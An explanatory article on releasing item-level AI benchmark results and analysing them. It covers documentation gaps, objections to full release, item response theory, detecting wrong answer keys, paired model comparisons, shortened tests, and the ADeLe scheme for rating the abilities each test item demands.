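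Ghosh and colleagues report that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation they look for, or 3 of 28 fields. Much of that documentation comes from automatically generated "benchmark cards", which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% complete for the rest. The low median therefore reflects how few benchmarks have cards more than how well their makers documented them.

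Missing settings would matter less if several groups tested each model and got the same result. However, 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Ghosh and colleagues found 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Chance will explain some of these gaps, since the threshold doesn't depend on how many items a test has. Chance is less likely to explain GPT-5's scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, which range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

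### What official guidance asks for

Governments have begun to say what evaluators should disclose, but they mostly stop short of asking for every item. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is part of a series by an international network of government AI institutes. It says that "the default posture should be to maximize transparency", and proposes that evaluators should at minimum:

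- state what the evaluation is for and which uses of the model it applies to
- explain what they measured and how
- identify the model or system and its settings
- report statistical uncertainty and other limits on the results
- disclose conflicts of interest.

The guidance recommends that evaluators give enough detail for others to repeat the evaluation where feasible, including the prompt and version of any model used as a judge, and that they describe their items as fully as is safe. But it does not call for reporting the result on each item, and it advises against publishing a benchmark's items in full.

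ISED Canada says its proposals are consistent with NIST AI 800-2, the US guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, and points to a report template from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Evaluators are not required to follow these documents.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further. For the most capable models, signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five samples might reveal a broken prompt or poor grading, but they are far too few to break the results down in new ways. They also go to the regulator, so outside researchers may never see them.

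### Objections to full release

The most serious worry is that published items will end up in training data. A model that has seen the questions and answers can score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. OpenEval argues that secrecy also makes leaks harder to prevent and detect. Developers can filter items out of their training data only if they know what those items are, and outsiders can search published item-level responses for signs that a model has memorized the test.

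That reply works best for developers who want to avoid leaks. ISED Canada is more pessimistic, because a developer can use released items to generate similar questions and train on those, which a filter for exact copies would miss. The risk also depends on what is already public. Anyone can download MMLU, so publishing models' responses to it adds fairly little risk, although the next model can train on correct responses as worked solutions. Releasing the items of a private test adds more, because the test was useful only while they were secret.

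Effort is a weaker objection, because the evaluator has already paid for the responses and only has to convert, check and upload them. Every Eval Ever provides converters for three widely used harnesses (HELM, Inspect and lm-eval-harness) and accepts incomplete records. By contrast, Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs in their collection would cost up to about $370,000. The real figure would be much higher, because they assumed responses of only 20 tokens and left out the extra cost of agents and reasoning models. Storage, corrections and coordination still cost money, and OpenEval's creators acknowledge that this work takes sustained funding.

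Privacy concerns and licences can prevent release altogether. Benchmarks like WildBench draw on real conversations, which may contain personal details, and some test items belong to publishers or examination boards. OpenEval calls for release only where it is legal and ethical.

Some test items are dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may contain correct answers, and a record of successful "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) shows people how to misuse the model. For such items, ISED Canada recommends publishing how the evaluator built and validated the test, perhaps with harmless synthetic examples. The evaluator could share jailbreak methods privately with the developer or with government institutes that can act on them.

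Commercial interest may be the hardest obstacle, because better tools do not remove it. A company gains little by helping outsiders find its model's failures, and competitors could use published responses to train their own models. Academics have a milder version of the same problem. In *Show me science*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica complains that AI papers often contain no example of the task being tested. She blames tight page limits and authors' wish to give reviewers less to criticise.

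The EvalEval Coalition tries to make omissions visible. Evaluation Cards shows which settings were disclosed and which were not, and keeps developers' results separate from independent ones. A guide from the coalition explains how to put a score on a model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record. In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, Jan Batzner predicts that reporting will improve once the community sets a new standard, and says that small companies could benefit most. His prediction is plausible for small companies that need to earn trust, but a market leader whose scores are already widely quoted has much less reason to change.

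### Releasing part of the data

One compromise between publishing everything and publishing a single number is to release most of the items and keep the rest secret. Suppose an evaluator splits 500 items at random, publishes 400 and keeps 100 secret. If a later model gets 85% of the public items right but only 70% of the secret ones, the gap is 15 points with a margin of error of about 10, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The model has probably trained on the public items or on something very similar. The split has to be random because otherwise the secret items might be harder.

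Outsiders can study the public items, but they have to trust the evaluator about the secret ones. ISED Canada thinks independent bodies are well suited to holding secret items, and warns that evaluators may need to withhold a large share of a test to reduce the risk substantially. Items also become less secret with use. When an evaluator tests a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, and only a contract or a promise prevents it from keeping them.

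Under verified access, the evaluator shows the full data to researchers who register and accept conditions, such as not passing it on. These researchers can check everything, including whether the stored answers are correct, but other people must rely on their conclusions. The evaluator also decides who gets access, which can create a conflict of interest if the evaluator is the company under scrutiny. Privacy law and licences still limit what the evaluator can share with registered researchers.

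With delayed release, the evaluator publishes the items after a fixed period, such as one round of evaluations. Everyone can eventually check the original claims, and the test stays private while people rely on its scores. But the check may come too late to affect decisions about whether to use the model, and the evaluator has to keep writing new items.

An evaluator can also publish each model's score on every item but withhold the items' text. Outsiders can then recalculate the margins of error, see whether two models fail on the same items, and spot suspicious items, such as those that weak models get right and strong models get wrong. However, they cannot read a suspicious item to check whether its stored answer is wrong, and they cannot sort the items by a new feature unless the evaluator also publishes labels for topic or difficulty.

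Sharing only the scores would suit hazardous or private tests, but the OpenEval and Every Eval Ever formats both require the content of each item. An evaluator who withheld it would have to fill that field with a placeholder.

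## What item-level records show about tests and models

The item-level records for a benchmark fit in a table with a row for each model, a column for each item and a score in each cell. The usual aggregate score is the average of a row. The columns give information about the test, such as which items are too easy and which may have a wrong answer key. Comparing two rows cell by cell gives a much better idea of whether one model's lead is real than comparing their averages does.

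### Difficulty and discrimination

The simplest analysis gives each item two numbers. The difficulty index is the item's average score across all models, as a share of the maximum:

p = total of the models' scores on the item / (number of models × maximum score).

Despite the name, a higher p means an easier item. Item discrimination measures whether the models that succeed on an item also do well on the rest of the test:

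r = correlation between the models' scores on the item and their total scores on all the other items.

Suppose five models score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on the other items. If only the best three get an item right, the proportion correct (p) is 0.6, and the correlation between the item and the other scores (r) is 0.87. If only the worst three get it right, p is still 0.6 but r is −0.87. An item with a negative r is worth checking because the question may be ambiguous, the stored answer may be wrong, or the item may test something different from the rest.

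*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applies both measures to two samples from the OpenEval collection. One covers 66 models from before November 2023 and 567 MMLU items. The other covers 72 models from after June 2024 and 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, whose makers wanted a harder and less noisy test than MMLU.

The models averaged 80% or more on 373 of the MMLU-Pro items but on only 2 of the MMLU items. More than a third of the MMLU-Pro items had therefore become easy for the generation of models tested on them. Those models were newer than the ones tested on MMLU, so the difference doesn't mean that MMLU-Pro is the easier test. On another 22 MMLU-Pro items, every model got the same result, so those items don't distinguish between the models.

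MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of items with low discrimination than MMLU. Among fairly hard items (p between 0.2 and 0.4), average discrimination was 0.29 on MMLU-Pro and 0.14 on MMLU. Some MMLU-Pro items still failed to separate strong models from weak ones, despite expert review.

The hardest MMLU items look the most suspicious. On 144 of the 567 items, the models averaged below 20%, while random guessing among four options would average 25%. The average discrimination of these items was about zero. Tempting wrong options, wrong answer keys or responses in the wrong format could each explain this, and identifying the cause would require reading the items and responses.

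Both measures depend on which models took the test. The OpenEval team tested this dependence by repeatedly drawing 72 models from a larger pool of 122. On average, the new difficulty estimates correlated at 0.99 with the originals and the new discrimination estimates at 0.97. Leaving out all the models from any one developer also changed little. However, these checks compare groups of roughly similar models, and a very different group of test-takers can give very different results. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared the discrimination of reading questions among language models with values calibrated on human test-takers. Within a proficiency level, the rank correlation was only 0.23, so a question that separates strong models from weak ones may not do the same for students.

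### Item response theory

The difficulty index mixes up the item and the models, because the same item can have a p of 0.3 among weak models and 0.9 among strong ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, tries to separate the two. Its two-parameter version assumes that

P(model m gets item i right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. The larger a is, the more sharply the chance rises around that point. On an item with b = 1 and a = 1, a model with ability 0 has a 27% chance and a model with ability 2 has a 73% chance. If a is 3, the chances are 5% and 95%.

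Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by searching for the values that would make the observed table of results most likely.

The formula assumes that a single ability drives success on every item. It also assumes that more ability never hurts (if a is positive), and that once you know a model's ability, its result on one item tells you nothing more about its result on another. The last assumption fails when several items share a reading passage. The first fails when one model is better at chemistry and another at law. More elaborate versions allow several abilities, or add a floor c for lucky guesses and a ceiling d for items that even very strong models sometimes miss:

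P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The estimates depend on the set of models in two ways, the simpler of which concerns the scale. Only the gap between a model's ability θ and an item's difficulty b matters, so adding the same amount to every θ and every b leaves all the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) sets the average ability of its models to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1. On such a scale, θ is population-dependent, meaning that it measures a model's ability relative to the other models in the sample. If someone adds ten stronger models and fits everything again, a model's θ will fall even though the model hasn't changed.

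A change of scale is easy to undo if the old and new samples share some items. If the formula were exactly true, the item estimates would otherwise stay the same whoever took the test, which is much of the theory's appeal. The second kind of dependence exists because the formula is only roughly true. If a new generation of models improves more at mathematics than at history, mathematics items become easier relative to history items, and shifting the scale cannot correct for that.

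Some items have no usable estimates. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 of about 21,000 items because every generative model gave the same answer. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an item's estimated difficulty becomes unstable when its discrimination is close to zero.

In *Lost in Benchmarks*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the method to analyse 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They found that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the ability of top models such as DeepSeek-V3 was well above 3.0, and they conclude that even the hardest items are far too easy for the best models. But their version of the formula estimates four numbers for each item from at most 12 right-or-wrong results, because they had only 12 models. An item that most models fail could have a high difficulty or a low ceiling, and 12 results are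 hardly enough to tell which. When they refitted the method on random subsets of the items, the new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95, but this check used the same 12 models.

Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when a model's answers to a question vary a lot at random between attempts, a few results can't reliably show that the question itself is at fault.

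### Finding wrong answer keys

Item response theory is more convincing as a way to find errors in the answer key. Stronger models should match the stored answer more often than weaker ones if it is right, and less often if it is wrong. Land and Bikel tested this on seven benchmarks with 114 models, leaving out any model whose pattern of right and wrong answers was too similar to another's. For each item, they fitted one curve with the ceiling d set to 1 and another with d set to 0, then checked which fit the results better.

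Of the 200 items that looked most suspicious, 95% had a wrong answer key. In one, about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked "better" claimed that women should take the lead in meetings. Many errors came from mechanical rules for building the benchmark, such as marking a response as correct because it passed a format check. Others were mistakes in older datasets that new benchmarks had copied.

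The 95% figure needs some caution because it partly measures how well strong models agree with each other. Items looked suspicious in the first place because strong models disagreed with the key, and GPT-5.4 then decided which keys were wrong after weighing the judgements of several strong models. A much cruder method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, did almost as well, at 91.5%.

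The wrong keys can also show that a model's results are suspect. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar models. A model that learned the task well should not agree with so many. Land and Bikel think it was either trained on benchmark data or tuned too closely to this kind of test, but the responses alone can't show which.

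### Which items go together

Difficulty and discrimination treat a benchmark as a measure of one thing. Factor analysis looks for several, by finding items that the same models tend to get right. It approximates the whole table with a few hidden quantities, called factors:

score of model m on item i ≈ average score on item i + (loading of i on factor 1 × strength of m on factor 1) + (the same for factor 2) + …

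An item's loading measures how strongly its results depend on a factor. The software finds the loadings and strengths from the scores alone, so a person or another model then has to read the items with the highest loadings and work out what they have in common.

The OpenEval study tried this on Task 15 of bAbI, an old set of simple reasoning exercises. The task is supposed to measure basic deduction. In a typical item, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must work out what Emily is afraid of. The researchers sorted about 1,000 items into three clusters by their loadings, and the clusters corresponded closely to the answer word. One contained only items with the answer "sheep". In another, 326 of 329 items had the answer "wolf". The third consisted almost entirely of "mouse" and "cat" items.

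If deduction alone explained the differences between models, the answer word wouldn't matter. Some models probably prefer certain animals as answers. A model that tends to say "wolf", perhaps because people often fear wolves, will do well on the items whose answer is "wolf" without deducing anything. The models may still be able to deduce, but part of the difference between their scores comes from something other than deduction. An average over the whole task would hide this effect of the answer word.

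On MMLU-Pro the results were more favourable to the benchmark. The researchers kept four factors and gave GPT-5 the 100 items with the largest loadings on each. After revising its suggestions, they described the factors as:

- formal, quantitative modelling in several steps
- recall of specialist knowledge with simple reasoning
- understanding and explaining concepts
- applying knowledge to particular cases.

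The factors correspond more closely to kinds of reasoning than to school subjects. For example, two psychology items loaded most strongly on different factors. One is about the main types of conduct disorder, and the other is about what a therapist should do when an ethics committee wants information about a former client. This fits the purpose of MMLU-Pro, which was designed to demand more reasoning than MMLU. The pattern also suggests that the usual breakdown by subject may miss the most important differences between models.

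As a check, the researchers compared scores on each factor's items with scores on two outside benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and Omni-MATH (Olympiad mathematics). They expected the quantitative factor to correlate with both, and the factor for particular cases to correlate more strongly with GPQA than with Omni-MATH. The results broadly matched these expectations, and the other two factors correlated more weakly with both benchmarks.

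The names of the factors are much less certain than the bAbI result, which anyone can check by counting the answer words. Many different sets of factors fit the same scores equally well, and researchers usually choose the set that is easiest to interpret. A separate analysis of the original MMLU gave five factors, four of which got the same names as factors from MMLU-Pro. That could mean the structure is stable, or just that GPT-5 and the researchers used the same vocabulary twice. The researchers call their interpretations exploratory.

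### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model C scores 80% on 1,000 items and model D scores 82%. Someone who sees only the two percentages has to treat them as independent, as if each model had taken a different test. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1000 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 1000) = 0.0175,

or about 1.75 points. The 95% interval for D's lead runs from −1.4 to 5.4 points, so the lead could easily be luck.

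But both models took the same test, and item-level records show where they differed:

| | D right | D wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C right | 780 | 20 |
| C wrong | 40 | 160 |

The models had the same result on 940 items, so those items don't contribute to the difference between them. We can score each item +1 if only D got it right, −1 if only C did, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.02, which is the same 2-point lead. The variance is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596, so the standard error is √(0.0596 / 1000) = 0.0077, or about 0.77 points. The interval now runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the lead.

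McNemar's test, an older method for the same problem, uses only the 60 items on which the models differed. The version of the formula in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives a statistic of (|40 − 20| − 1)² / (40 + 20) = 6.0. A value at least that large would occur about 1.4% of the time if the models were equally good.

This cannot be determined from the percentages alone. If D alone had been right on 140 items and C alone on 120, C and D would still have scored 80% and 82%, but the standard error would have been about 1.6 points and D's lead would not have been significant.

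Miller (2024) brought paired comparison to wide attention among evaluators of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, although the statistics are much older. Miller also gives a formula for people who don't have the full records:

paired standard error = √(SE_C² + SE_D² − 2 × SE_C × SE_D × correlation).

Here SE_C and SE_D are the standard errors of the two scores, and the correlation, about 0.81 in the example, is between the two models' results on each item. Miller suggests publishing this correlation whenever a report compares two models. The reduction in standard error is smaller when the models differ more. For Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE, the correlation of 0.42 would reduce it by about a quarter.

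Standard errors need another correction when items are related. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get many questions wrong. Miller found that treating each passage as a group tripled the standard error of one model's DROP score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The same correction applies to paired differences. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, makes comparisons of this kind directly from a table of items.

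Wang refined the approach by distinguishing noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same question. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the answers usually add more noise than the questions once the comparison is paired. Evaluators can reduce the noise in the answers by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 items, two models typically need to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaged scores lowers it to between 2 and 4.

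Wang also gives a rule of thumb that, on tests with one answer per item, the paired standard error is usually about the same as the standard error of a single model's score. For models C and D that would be about 1.3 points, well above the 0.77 in the example, and a 2-point lead would not be significant. C and D therefore agree more often than most pairs do. Pairing always makes sense when the records are available, but with one answer per item it often won't be enough to make a lead this small significant.

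None of these methods covers every source of error. The prompt and the choice of judge can also change a score. Messing (2026) found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

### Shorter tests

Running one model on a large benchmark such as HELM can cost more than $10,000, and developers often want to test many versions of a model during training. If many items give nearly the same information, an evaluator could run a few of them and estimate the full score.

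Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, did this with item response theory. They started from the item-level results of about 400 models and proceeded in four steps:

1. Use the earlier models' results to estimate each item's difficulty and the abilities it depends on.
2. Sort the items into 100 clusters with similar estimates, and keep the item nearest the centre of each cluster.
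3. Run the new model on those 100 items, and weight each result by the size of its cluster.
4. Estimate the new model's abilities from the same results, predict its success on the items it skipped, and combine this prediction with the weighted average.

Estimates based on 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 items were within 2 points of the full score on average. For comparison, if a model has 70% accuracy, its score on 100 random items would be off by about 3.7 points on average.

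A later project, metabench, used results from more than 5,000 models to shrink six benchmarks to less than 3% of their items. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes its method as dividing the range of abilities into bands and picking the most informative item for each. In the two-parameter item response model, an item's information is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the chance of success. Information is therefore highest for strongly discriminating items that the AI model being tested has an even chance of getting right. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the same principle to choose items during the test, based on the model's estimated ability so far.

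All of these methods need results from earlier models, which don't exist for a new or private benchmark. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) chooses items by their content instead. GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on how much it requires each of 16 abilities and kinds of knowledge. An algorithm then groups items with similar ratings and keeps one from each group. The table shows the average error, in points, on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks with 28,659 items.

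| Items used | Random choice | tinyBenchmarks method | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 (0.25%) | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 143 (0.5%) | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 287 (1%) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 573 (2%) | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Scales++ is one point better than random choice on the smallest test, but this advantage disappears by 573 items. It did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where Bean, Seedat and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5. With 1% of the items, the average error was 3.5 points for Scales++ and 5.3 for random choice. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2 points.

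*Random Is Almost Enough* (2026) reports that a carefully selected random subset of test items matches the best of the more elaborate methods even when there are hundreds of earlier models to learn from, and outperforms them when there are only a few.

The greatest danger is that a new model may differ from the earlier ones. Bowyer and colleagues developed a method that picks items closely related to the total score but not to one another, and uses regression to predict the total from them. They tested it and several competing methods with 30 earlier models and 10% of the items. In one test, the new models resembled the earlier ones. In the other, the earlier models came from the weaker half of the leaderboard and the new ones from the top 30%. The errors are again in points, and they give more weight to large misses than a simple average would.

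| Method | New models similar | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues' regression | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Clusters of items with similar results | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| tinyBenchmarks method | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Random choice | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Random choice with correction | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The best method for familiar models was one of the worst for stronger ones. It put 24% of pairs of strong models in the wrong order, compared with 12% for choosing items at random. It does worse on stronger models because it uses weaker models' results to identify informative items. A much stronger model may pass nearly all of those items, and its total is higher than any in the data used to fit the regression.

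The last row shows a method by Zhang and colleagues that avoids most of this problem. It runs the new model on randomly chosen items and uses the earlier models' results to predict its performance on the rest. It then measures how far off such predictions are on the items the model was run on, and corrects the estimate by that amount.

Shortened tests lose much less accuracy when a model comes from a new developer than when it is far more capable than earlier models. When Bowyer and colleagues held out a whole family of models, such as all of Meta's Llama models, the error of their method stayed at 1.9 points. Maia Polo and colleagues also found that their method held up on models released slightly later than those it had learned from. But they warned that errors could grow if models improve rapidly or fail easy questions while solving hard ones, and they recommended updating the selected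 items regularly. A shortened test is a reasonable choice for testing successive versions of one model during training, but random items are safer for a new model that may be the strongest yet.

Even an accurate short test estimates only the overall score. A 100-item version of MMLU averages fewer than two items for each of its 57 subjects, so an evaluator who wants to know how a model does in law or chemistry must run many more items in those subjects.

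## Annotating test items with the abilities they demand

ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") uses a language model to rate how much each test item demands of 18 abilities, based on the item's text. Item response theory, by contrast, estimates an item's difficulty from models' results, which doesn't explain why the item is hard. Zhou and colleagues, who work mainly at Cambridge, Princeton, Valencia and Microsoft Research Asia, released ADeLe in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. The ratings describe only the items, but researchers can combine them with a model's results to estimate the model's abilities.

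### The 18 scales

Zhou and colleagues started from an existing list of 14 abilities that draws on human psychology, animal research and AI. They kept seven that apply to text and split some of them to make 11 cognitive scales. They then added five scales for knowledge and two for other features that make an item harder.

| Type | Scale | What the item requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Attention and scan | Finding specific elements in a stream of information |
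| | Verbal comprehension | Understanding text |
| | Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words |
| | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts and drawing analogies |
| | Identifying relevant information | Recognising what helps to solve the task |
| | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and directing one's own thinking |
| | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge |
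| | Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want or feel |
| | Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises |
| | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities |
| | Spatio-physical reasoning | Understanding how objects are arranged and interact |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, engineering and similar fields |
| | Everyday knowledge | Facts that most people in a society pick up |
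| | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science |
| | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology |
| | Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, literature |
| Other | Atypicality | Coping with an unusual task |
| | Volume | Getting through a lot of work |

Identifying relevant information, critical thinking and calibration together make up a broader category, metacognition.

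### How an item gets its ratings

Each scale has a rubric that describes the ability and six levels of demand for it, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). The rubric gives three example items for each level. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

In the Sally–Anne test from child psychology, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket might be level 4 on mind modelling but level 0 on quantitative reasoning. Among the mathematics items in the *Nature* supplement by Zhou and colleagues, finding the length of a 4 by 6 cm picture after enlarging it to a width of 10 cm is level 2 on knowledge of formal sciences. A geometry problem about reflecting part of a triangle is level 3 on quantitative reasoning, and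 a question about whether a certain kind of polynomial exists is level 5.

OpenAI's GPT-4o made the ratings. Each time, it received one rubric and one item, reasoned step by step, and finished with a whole number from 0 to 5. The 18 ratings make up the item's demand profile. A medical question about a 58-year-old man received these:

| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 5 | Applied sciences |
| 4 | Natural sciences |
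| 3 | Comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal sciences, volume |
| 1 | Expression, calibration |
| 0 | Abstraction, mind modelling, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social sciences |

The profile suggests that a model is more likely to fail this item because it lacks medical knowledge than because it can't do the arithmetic.

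A level 3 in logic should be about as demanding as a level 3 in chemistry. To achieve this, Zhou and colleagues tied the levels to the share of people who could solve an item. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l, which means one in 10 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4. The rule comes from looking at education statistics, not from testing people on the items, and it is only approximate. By this rule, an item that one person in 10 gets right is at level 2. But Zhou and colleagues also say that a ten-option question would be at level 1 for guessing, because one guesser in 10 gets it right. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which applies the same rubrics, restates the rule as

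level ≈ log₁₀(√10 / p),

where p is the share of people who succeed. This formula puts the same item at 1.5.

Zhou and colleagues also want the levels to work like metres or seconds, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. They take this to mean that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success. That doesn't fit the logistic curves they use, in which each extra level subtracts the same amount from the log-odds. If a model has an ability of 4 and the curve's slope is 1, the log-odds are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4. Reading the levels as ordered steps is safer.

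### Memorised, bundled and guessable items

The two remaining scales and a separate measure of guessing cover factors that can change a score even when the abilities a benchmark is meant to test stay the same.

Atypicality rates how unlikely the task is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in other tests. If the rating is low, a model may have memorised the answer. GPT-4o has to judge familiarity from the item's text, and it can be wrong. For example, it gave the highest level to a question about where the film director Lotte Reiniger lived in 1980–81. Human raters put the question at level 3, and GPT-4o then answered it correctly.

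Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, require no more mathematical skill than one. But a model that gets each addition right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Benchmark makers often make tests harder in this way, and the resulting low scores can understate a model's ability.

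*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, reported that reasoning models fail on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles get large enough. A tower of five discs takes at least 31 moves and a tower of ten takes 1,023. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish the first puzzle 97% of the time and the second only 36% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues applied their rubrics to the puzzles, the reasoning levels stayed in the middle of the scale (roughly 2 to 4), and they attribute the failures mainly to volume. Such failures still matter to people who give AI agents long tasks, because they need the agents to avoid mistakes over many steps. The ADeLe Team, in a 2026 article promoting the method, points out that METR's measure of AI progress, the length of task a model can complete, resembles the volume scale.

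Unguessability, the measure of guessing, needs no rubric. According to the ADeLe project's website, it is the percentage of guesses that would be wrong, calculated from the number of options. A question with four options scores 75, one with ten scores 90, and a good open-ended question scores close to 100. Adding options makes a test harder without demanding any more ability.

### Choosing the items

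Zhou and colleagues looked for benchmarks in the 2024 proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and added some from elsewhere. They required tests to be public, have objective answers, contain no AI-written content and offer at least four options on any multiple-choice question. Leading models of the time also had to score below 75%. This left 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. They randomly sampled up to 500 items from each task, for a total of 21,996.

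The researchers then removed items that looked faulty. GPT-4o checked each item for a wrong stored answer, a subjective question or ambiguous wording, and the researchers dropped the 16% that received the worst possible score on any of these. A person reviewed 50 flagged items of each kind and agreed with about 70% of the flags for subjectivity and ambiguity. For wrong answers, the reviewer agreed with only 32% of the flags and was unsure about another 62%. Later, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded GPT-4o's answers, and the researchers dropped about 12% of the remaining items because the graders did not reach the same clear verdict.

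The final collection has 16,108 items and 289,944 ratings, but its coverage of what AI systems do is uneven. MMLU-Pro supplies 34% of the items, and TimeBench, a group of benchmarks about dates and the order of events, supplies another 19%.

### Agreement between GPT-4o and people

To check the ratings, Zhou and colleagues drew 50 items for each scale, with at least three at every level. Five co-authors rated the items, with three rating each one. They worked alone, then met to discuss any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more. They settled smaller differences by majority vote.

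They measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would have:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings).

An r_WG of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers generally consider 0.7 good. The human raters averaged 0.83 before their discussion, ranging from 0.70 on social sciences to 0.91 on several scales. GPT-4o's agreement with their final consensus averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 on applied sciences to 0.94 on natural sciences and verbal expression. The preprint calls the 0.86 a Spearman correlation in one place, but its methods section and the *Nature* supplement both identify it as r_WG.

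These scores make the agreement look closer than it is. With six levels, random ratings have a variance of 2.92, while two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, so two raters who always differed by one level would still score 0.83. By the same formula, an average of 0.86 implies a typical difference (the root mean square) of about 0.9 levels between GPT-4o and the consensus. Under the rule of thumb, one level is a tenfold difference in how many people could solve the item.

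GPT-4o's higher figure (0.86, against 0.83 for the humans) does not show that it is the better rater. The humans were compared with one another, while GPT-4o was compared with a consensus, which is less noisy than any one person's ratings. The human raters also co-authored the study, so people new to the rubrics might agree less. Zhou and colleagues attribute the human disagreements to misread terms, gaps in specialist knowledge, cultural differences and tiredness.

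The *Nature* supplement lists examples where GPT-4o and the human consensus differed by at least two levels on an item's most demanding scale. GPT-4o gave the higher rating in every example. For example, it rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 on knowledge of applied sciences, while the humans rated it at 0, perhaps because they regarded it as pure biology. GPT-4o then answered the question correctly. The supplement counts such cases in GPT-4o's favour because "the LLM annotates them as easier", but its table shows that GPT-4o rated them as harder.

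The ratings were fairly stable in two other tests. When the researchers shuffled the answer options on 200 multiple-choice items, the agreement between GPT-4o's old and new ratings was 0.92. When other models did the rating, agreement with the human consensus was 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3, from another company, and 0.74 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

### What benchmarks turn out to demand

A benchmark's demand profile shows how many of its items fall at each level of each scale. Zhou and colleagues use it to check whether a benchmark is sensitive, meaning that its items cover a range of levels on the ability it claims to test, and specific, meaning that its items don't vary much in what they demand of other abilities. bAbI's deduction task lacked specificity in a similar sense, because results depended on the answer word.

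Many benchmarks fail at least one check. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* gives two examples. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to test logical reasoning but also requires specialist knowledge and metacognition. TimeQA is supposed to test reasoning about time but contains only items of medium difficulty. Most benchmarks in the collection require no mind modelling or spatial reasoning.

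The ADeLe Team scored 14 of the benchmarks on how well the abilities they are claimed to measure match their profiles. The team gives no formula, but every score fits the number of scales both claimed and measured, divided by the number either claimed or measured. For example, SciBench has five scales that are claimed or measured, and its score of 40% corresponds to two that are both.

| Benchmark | What it claims to measure | Matches | Score |
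|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | Scientific problem-solving | 2 of 5 | 40% |
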